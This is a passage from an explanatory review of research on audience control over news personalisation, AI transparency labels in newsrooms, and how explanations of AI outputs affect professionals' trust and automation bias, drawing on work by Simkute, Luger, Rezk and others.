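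### Readers who wanted control

News audiences have less information than journalists and no training days. Anna Marie Rezk led two studies of what audiences wanted from personalised news, with Luger and BBC researchers among her co-authors. For *User-centric tensions* (2024), Rezk, Simkute and colleagues consulted 211 people in the UK, aged 16 to 34. They first asked 106 of them about the benefits and harms of personalised media, and interviewed ten of that group. They then asked the other 105 to rate particular practices from 1 to 10 for benefit or comfort.

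Participants thought the benefits outweighed the harms, but were conflicted about how comfortable they felt. They wanted more control, more openness and less data collection, especially of demographic details, without getting worse recommendations. These wishes may be hard to satisfy together, since recommenders use data about people to choose what to recommend.

People may also ask for control in a survey and then never use it. Rezk, Simkute and colleagues, in *Agency Aspirations* (2024), examined this with 16 people recruited through a university. They built a fictional recommender called NAIRS, which they meant to be provocative. Each participant answered ten questions about their news habits and then went through between six and 18 stories, choosing whether to like, dislike or skip each one or just press "next". NAIRS scored them on four pairs of traits:

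| Trait pair | What changed the score |
|---|---|
| Proactive or receptive | Pressing like, dislike or skip counted as proactive; pressing "next" counted against it |
| Variety or loyalty (news outlets) | A like, or more than five seconds on a story, added a point for its outlet; a dislike or skip removed one |
| Exploration or familiarity (topics) | The same points, given to the story's topic |
| Attentive or distracted | Staying over 15 seconds beyond the expected reading time counted as distracted |

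The four pairs combine into 16 "News Personality Types", with names such as "The Loyal Scroller". The scoring imitated the crude way real recommenders draw conclusions from behaviour. Someone who stayed on a story because it made them angry would count as interested in the topic. One participant said that reports of racist incidents made them both mad and keen to read more.

NAIRS then showed each participant their type and a matching newsfeed, and let them choose a different type. Most were pleased to have the choice, but only seven of the 16 used it. Some of the others agreed with the assessment. One distrusted the system and did not want to give it more information, and another reasoned that they could just leave. Even some who changed their type said that in everyday life they would not have the time or would soon stop caring.

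Rezk and colleagues call this a behaviour-intention gap but warn that the label alone is too simple. It may even be misleading, because seven out of 16 is a high proportion for first-time users, and a reader can sensibly want the right to correct a profile even if it does not yet need correcting.

### A profile that changed within the hour

In the second round of the experiment, participants readily made sense of an unexplained decision. After they had read more stories, NAIRS displayed a message to all 16 that it was overriding their type. The message attributed the override to an algorithm for half of them and to an editor's rules for the other half, though the calculation was identical. Many decided that their interests had shifted or that the system had got to know them better. "I think now this is like my real self," said one participant, who had also accepted the first assessment.

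The published results give reason to doubt these explanations. Among the nine people who had kept their first type, the override reversed 20 of 36 traits, and all nine people moved from "exploration" to "familiarity". The scoring rules are much more likely to have produced this change than nine people all narrowing their interests in a session of about an hour. Rezk and colleagues concede that their test for changed behaviour may have been too strict, but they still see an opportunity for designers to show people that a system is learning about them. With a system this erratic, such a display would encourage people to trust an unreliable profile.

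NAIRS showed participants what it had decided but not why, which several found frustrating. One wanted only to hear what they had done in the last two articles to cause the change. Others did not need to know. Participants also disagreed about who should be in charge. Some trusted an editor's judgement, while others suspected that a human editor would have a motive.

One participant wanted to see why NAIRS had chosen a type so that people could contest it, while another would have valued an explanation even if they could not change anything. Rezk and colleagues recommend showing users which of their actions led to which recommendations, so they can challenge particular traits. They did not test such a feature, and their participants came from a university and used a fictional system once.

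### When disclosure lowers trust

Some of Rezk's participants said that openness made them trust NAIRS more, and one said so about an unexplained override. News organisations cannot count on the same response. *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (Lohn and Simon, 2025) examines how the Financial Times tells readers and staff about its use of AI. Lohn and Simon read internal documents and held 13 interviews with 12 senior people at the newspaper between May and July 2025.

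The Financial Times labels AI features that no journalist checks more prominently than work that AI assisted and a journalist edited. Lohn and Simon identify nine factors behind these choices, including the law, the risk of error, readers' expectations and commercial sensitivities. Page layout also matters, and the newspaper has found it difficult to label AI consistently on mobile phones.

They also warn of "transparency backfire", an effect found in earlier research, in which telling readers about AI reduces their trust in the news. The Financial Times interviews show that managers take this effect seriously, but they do not measure it, because Lohn and Simon did not interview readers. The paper discloses that Lohn was also the newspaper's product director for AI, which gave her unusual access to her colleagues and a stake in the policy she was studying.

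Jones and colleagues warned in 2023 that news organisations could lose trust both by disclosing their use of AI and by failing to. But losing trust is not always harmful, so calibrated trust is a better aim. A label that makes readers cautious about a summary no journalist has checked is useful, but the same label would mislead them if it made them doubt a careful report whose author used AI only to transcribe an interview and then corrected the transcript.

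A more specific label could help readers tell these cases apart by stating what the software did and who checked it. The technology publisher CNET tried something similar, telling readers in a disclaimer that an AI engine had assisted with an article and that editorial staff had reviewed, fact-checked and edited it. But CNET had to issue multiple corrections to its AI-written articles, so readers had reason to ask how thorough the checking was.

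## How explanations should support judgement and accountability, 2019 to 2026

Staff who check an AI system's work, as CNET's did, can protect readers only if they know when to overrule it. *Explainability for experts* (Simkute, Luger and colleagues, 2021) considered what such staff need. The lead author, Auste Simkute, was a doctoral student at Edinburgh, and the co-authors included Bronwyn Jones and Rhianne Jones from BBC research. According to UKRI's funding record for the studentship, *Ensuring Intelligibility in AI/Data-driven Tools and Experiences*, Luger was the primary supervisor and the aim was to make algorithmic decisions intelligible to the people they affect. Simkute came to concentrate instead on people who make decisions with the help of algorithms, such as doctors, social workers and journalists.

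### Why accountability depends on understanding

The argument starts from the premise that when an algorithm informs a decision, people can fairly be held accountable for the result only if they could have questioned the output and rejected it. To question it, they need some idea of how the system reached it and where the system tends to fail, which explanations are supposed to provide. Simkute and colleagues judge that current explanation methods do this badly and can introduce their own biases. They conclude that designers should fit explanations to how professionals actually make decisions.

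Simkute's doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024), grew out of this work and gives an example from social services. Software scores unemployed people on variables such as age, education and type of housing, and warns a social worker about anyone at risk of long-term unemployment. The social worker may know that a claimant has just finished a training course. But unless she knows what went into the score, she cannot tell whether it already takes the course into account, so she cannot sensibly adjust it.

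Employers and regulators sometimes hold people responsible for outcomes they had little power to change. Simkute cites Wagner's analysis of such cases in self-driving cars, border searches and social media moderation. An explanation would not have helped these people much, because a moderator who understands why the software removed a post still needs the time and authority to restore it.

Doctors and social workers belong in this research because most are not experts in AI, but their expertise in their own fields means they want explanations for different purposes than the public does. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) separates "operators", who know the field but not the technology and use a model's output to make decisions, from "subjects", who often know neither and are affected by the result. A doctor has to combine the output with medical knowledge, while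 a patient may want to understand or contest the diagnosis and has no professional routine for an explanation to fit into. Advice about supporting expert routines therefore does not apply to patients. Warnings about misplaced trust probably do, since the students who took Copilot's citations as proof made much the same mistake as some of the professionals in Simkute's review.

### Explanations that people trust too much

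Several experiments in that review found that explanations encouraged automation bias. Bussone and colleagues found that detailed explanations of a system's diagnoses made healthcare professionals rely on it too much. The professionals assumed that the system reasoned as they did. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the combined accuracy of the human and the AI.

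For example, a doctor might read a wrong diagnosis supported by ten findings from the patient's record. All ten are genuine, and she recognises each as medically relevant. She would have to redo the diagnosis herself to discover that they point to a different disease, but the long list makes that seem unnecessary.

Higher trust is a poor measure of whether explanations work. Suppose a hypothetical system gives a doctor 80 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones. Without explanations, she accepts 60 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 76 and 17. A developer might report the rise in her acceptance rate from 65% to 93% as an improvement, but she now follows more than three times as many errors. Calibrated trust would mean accepting more of the correct recommendations without accepting more of the wrong ones. Simkute prefers the term "meaningful trust",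 meaning an informed judgement about whether to rely on an output. The difference matters because someone could match their reliance to a system's accuracy by luck and then struggle to justify a decision.

Expertise doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues showed doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong, and told them it came from either an AI or a human expert. Doctors with more experience of the task thought less of the advice when told it came from an AI. But wrong advice made all the doctors less accurate, regardless of its stated source.

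However, a study of 1,345 civil servants, which Simkute also cites, found no significant evidence of automation bias. The researchers suggest that people are more prone to it in fields such as aviation, where they are used to reliable automation. People can also rely on AI too little. In another study, intelligence workers lost trust in an AI system after it underperformed, and used it less or stopped using it.

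Technical explanations can also help when they suit the question. Dodge and colleagues found that showing the values behind a decision alongside similar cases helped people notice that a system had treated two individuals unfairly. Describing the training data did more to improve their view of the system's overall fairness. Dhar and colleagues similarly match methods to people. They recommend counterfactuals, which state what would have changed an outcome, for operators and subjects, and leave tracing a model's internal circuits to developers.

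### Expertise, risk and time

The 2021 paper proposes the Expertise, Risk and Time framework to guide designers. It draws on studies of naturalistic decision-making, how people decide in real working conditions. Each of the framework's three factors affects how much explanation a person can use.

- **Expertise.** Inexperienced weather forecasters tend to follow a fixed procedure, while experienced ones work flexibly from a mental model of the weather. The same explanation is unlikely to suit both.
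- **Risk.** A mistake in a medical diagnosis costs more than a poor film recommendation, so it justifies more checking.
- **Time pressure.** When van der Waa and colleagues gave healthcare professionals a triage task with little time, most paid no attention to the explanations, either because they were rushed or because they already trusted the system.

The thesis applies the framework to two speculative newsroom tools, one of which suggests images for news stories. Suppose the tool offers a photograph for a feature about gardening. An experienced picture editor can see at once whether it suits the story, and an explanation of the match would only slow her down. The situation is different if a junior editor needs a picture of a man police have just arrested. Publishing a photograph of someone else with the same name could do serious harm, so he needs to check carefully, but the newsroom wants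 to publish within minutes and he has no time to study how the software compared faces and text. The tool could instead show the photograph's date, source and original caption beside the image, with a warning if it had matched only the name.

The second case is difficult for any designer because the decision is risky and the editor has little time. A short explanation may leave out something he needs, but he may not read a long one. Sometimes a newsroom rule requiring him to get a second opinion before publishing is a better solution than an explanation.

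The framework is a conceptual proposal based on existing research. Simkute later ran workshops in which BBC interface designers made concrete design suggestions for it. Such workshops can show whether designers find the framework usable, but finding out whether it helps editors would require a different test. For example, researchers could give editors an interface built on the framework, mix some wrong photographs in with the right ones, and count how many of the wrong ones the editors publish.

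In the thesis, Simkute also asks what happens to professional skill over time. New staff may understand AI but lack experience of the job, while older colleagues have the experience but may not understand AI. She suggests that explanations could teach both groups, for instance through analogies, contrasting cases and prompts to reflect on what they already know. On some stories, the junior editor might have to choose a picture before seeing the software's choice, and then compare the two.

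Buçinca and colleagues found that interventions designed to make people think reduced overreliance, but people liked them less than ordinary explanations. To address this, Simkute suggests using demanding explanations intermittently. This seems sensible, though much depends on when they appear. If the software interrupts only when its confidence is low, the editor gets no help with mistakes it makes with high confidence. Random interruptions would help catch some of those, but would also waste time on gardening pictures.

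### Scientists who could not open the software

Simkute had planned to spend six months with journalists at the BBC, but the pandemic sent most of them home and the fieldwork never took place. The main field study in the thesis is about scientists who were collecting more data than anyone could process by hand. An in-house team had built AI software to help, but few scientists were using it. The thesis does not name their organisation, but in the acknowledgements Simkute thanks staff at the Rosalind Franklin Institute, a British research centre, for taking part.

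Simkute spent four days in the open-plan office and interviewed ten people: five scientists, four software developers, and the AI team's leader, who was also science director. She also asked the scientists to demonstrate the software they used, but three of the five could not open it. One scientist, who had hundreds of datasets waiting, said, "I find the command line the most difficult thing ever." The same scientist said that struggling alone "makes you feel stupid sometimes". One of Luger and Sellen's participants had said much the same about a voice assistant.

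All five scientists had attended training. But the developers had installed the software before their workshops began, so the scientists had never practised the step they later failed to complete. The developers considered installation common sense and took the absence of complaints as a good sign, but the scientists were too embarrassed to ask.

The team leader did not want to make the software too easy to use, because people who hadn't learned how it worked might accept terrible results without noticing. Some difficulty at the start served as a safeguard against automation bias. The worry was reasonable, but the difficulty kept out scientists who were skilled in statistics and well placed to recognise a bad result, because they lacked practice in typing installation commands. People who have that practice may still be poor judges of biological images.

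The software had a slider for judging reliability, which could hide all results below a chosen level of certainty, such as 90%. None of the scientists knew about it. When Simkute asked how they were supposed to find out, the team leader checked the training booklet and found that it did not mention the slider. Another developer tried to demonstrate the confidence display but could not get it to run.

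Most of the scientists had not thought about explanations. When asked how to decide whether to rely on the software, one first mentioned thorough testing and its use by other people, and then "gut feeling". With other software, this scientist already used a more careful method, checking a few results by eye and then more if several were wrong. That is a fair way to decide how much to trust the software, and it requires no explanation from the machine. It works because a biologist can see when the software has outlined the wrong part of an image, whereas a social worker cannot tell that a risk score is wrong by looking at it.

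Two of the scientists worked with the developers on joint projects and got on much better. One said the two sides seemed at first to be speaking different languages, and needed about three months of weekly meetings to understand each other. After that, the scientists asked basic questions without embarrassment, tested unfinished versions and suggested improvements. The developers learned too. One of them had earlier spent months working alone on a tool, then heard that the scientists had needed it three months before and now wanted something else.

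Simkute concludes that, before offering explanations, organisations should plan training with the scientists, support them through the first weeks, show what the software can do for their own projects, and agree rules for working together. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from ten people at one organisation. The two collaborators may also have done better because one had programmed before and both had projects that depended on the software.

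The order is hard to dispute for these scientists, because nobody can read an explanation inside a program that won't open. It applies less well to chatbots, which need no installation. Anyone can start using one in a minute, without training or a developer nearby, so the team leader's fear that people will unknowingly accept bad results becomes more pressing.

### What developers wrote for nurses and patients

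The scientists could ask in person, but most people depend on whatever explanation a developer has written in advance. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026) tested how well developers write these explanations. Their 194 participants were graduate students on a course about building machine-learning software, and most had already worked or done research in data science or software engineering. They had also received several hours of teaching on explanation methods.

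Each student spent about eight hours explaining an imaginary device that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The device grades the disease from 0 to 4. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The students wrote general documentation and an explanation of a single diagnosis. The researchers concentrated on versions of the documentation meant for nurses and versions of the explanation meant for patients.

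In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy. Some got a single sentence requiring plain, accessible explanations, and others got a detailed list as well. The stated purpose was either to protect people's dignity or to help humans and AI work together, and some versions stated no purpose. These differences had little effect. In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy and lost marks if they ignored it.

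The researchers judged 88% of the solutions likely to be incomprehensible to anyone without machine-learning expertise. In the first experiment, nearly all the explanations of a single diagnosis highlighted parts of the eye photograph, but almost half did not say what the highlighting meant. One student printed a row of numbers showing how much each pixel along the top edge of the image had contributed. One of the few good examples named the disease, said that it could lead to blindness and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently.

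Enforcing the policy changed what the students included more than how clearly they wrote. They more often described the device's limitations and how to report misuse, and when writing for nurses they paid more attention to how a clinic would use the device. But only 20% reported which personal data the device had used, and the researchers still judged 86% of the patient explanations too technical. Across both experiments, only four patient explanations met the policy's required reading level. The researchers measured reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which has the same weaknesses as the SMOG scores in Luger's study of energy contracts.

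Nahar and colleagues judged the explanations themselves, drawing on interviews with medical staff, people with diabetes and regulators. They did not show the explanations to nurses or patients, so the 88% is an estimate of how many would fail, although a patient would be very unlikely to understand the row of pixel values. The students also had no access to users. The detailed policy called for evidence that the explanations worked, which the students could hardly collect without that access. Professional teams may do better if their employers arrange meetings with users. The researchers recommend interviews with users, practice with stand-in patients like that given to medical students, and more specific guidance from policymakers.

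### Art, BRAID and the limits of technical expertise

Luger has also supported approaches that do not start with developers. She co-authored *Experiential AI* (2019), led by Drew Hemment, which proposes using art to make algorithms understandable. An exhibition might give visitors a feeling for how a machine sorts faces, and could reach people who would never read a manual. But a nurse could not use it to decide whether to believe an AI system's result for a particular patient, so art seems better suited to public debate about AI than to individual decisions.

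The arts play a larger part in Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), which Luger leads with the philosopher Shannon Vallor. According to Design Informatics' *Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID)*, the Arts and Humanities Research Council is funding the six-year programme with £15.9 million, and its partners are the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The programme aims to bring arts and humanities research into work on responsible AI and to connect universities with industry, policymakers and regulators. BRAID's *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* describes responsible AI as a "contested and negotiated set of social expectations", which implies that engineers cannot settle its meaning alone.

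BRAID also funded *Explainability in Expert Contexts* (Simkute, 2024), a report on AI in public services such as policing, healthcare and immigration. Simkute argues that professionals must keep control of sensitive decisions because AI systems cannot account for unusual cases.

Vallor and Luger (2023) make a broader argument in *A shrinking path to safety*, an essay for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The government was recruiting technical specialists to deal with the risks of the most advanced AI. Vallor and Luger agree that it needed them but object to relying on them alone. They point out that engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and that women died in crashes at much higher rates as a result. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, often missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the Covid-19 pandemic.

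Vallor and Luger also ask who decides which risks count. The summit left out systems that its organisers considered low-risk, to which they respond, "'low risk' to whom?" A benefits-scoring system might do great harm to a claimant it wrongly rejects, even if it poses no threat to humanity. Technical tests can estimate how often wrong rejections happen, but they cannot determine how many a society should tolerate.

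The essay, published by the Edinburgh Futures Institute, is about safety and does not discuss explanations or automation bias. The claims about those subjects come from Simkute's thesis and the paper Simkute and Luger wrote with three others, so they should not be credited to Luger alone. Both the essay and this other work argue that technical skill is not enough to make a system safe to rely on.

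The car and oximeter examples support the essay's argument well, because both sets of designers overlooked people unlike those they had in mind. The essay's proposed remedy is less certain to work. Vallor and Luger want engineers to work with lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, designers, artists and civil society groups. Most of these are professionals too, and they could still overlook the claimant if nobody consulted her.
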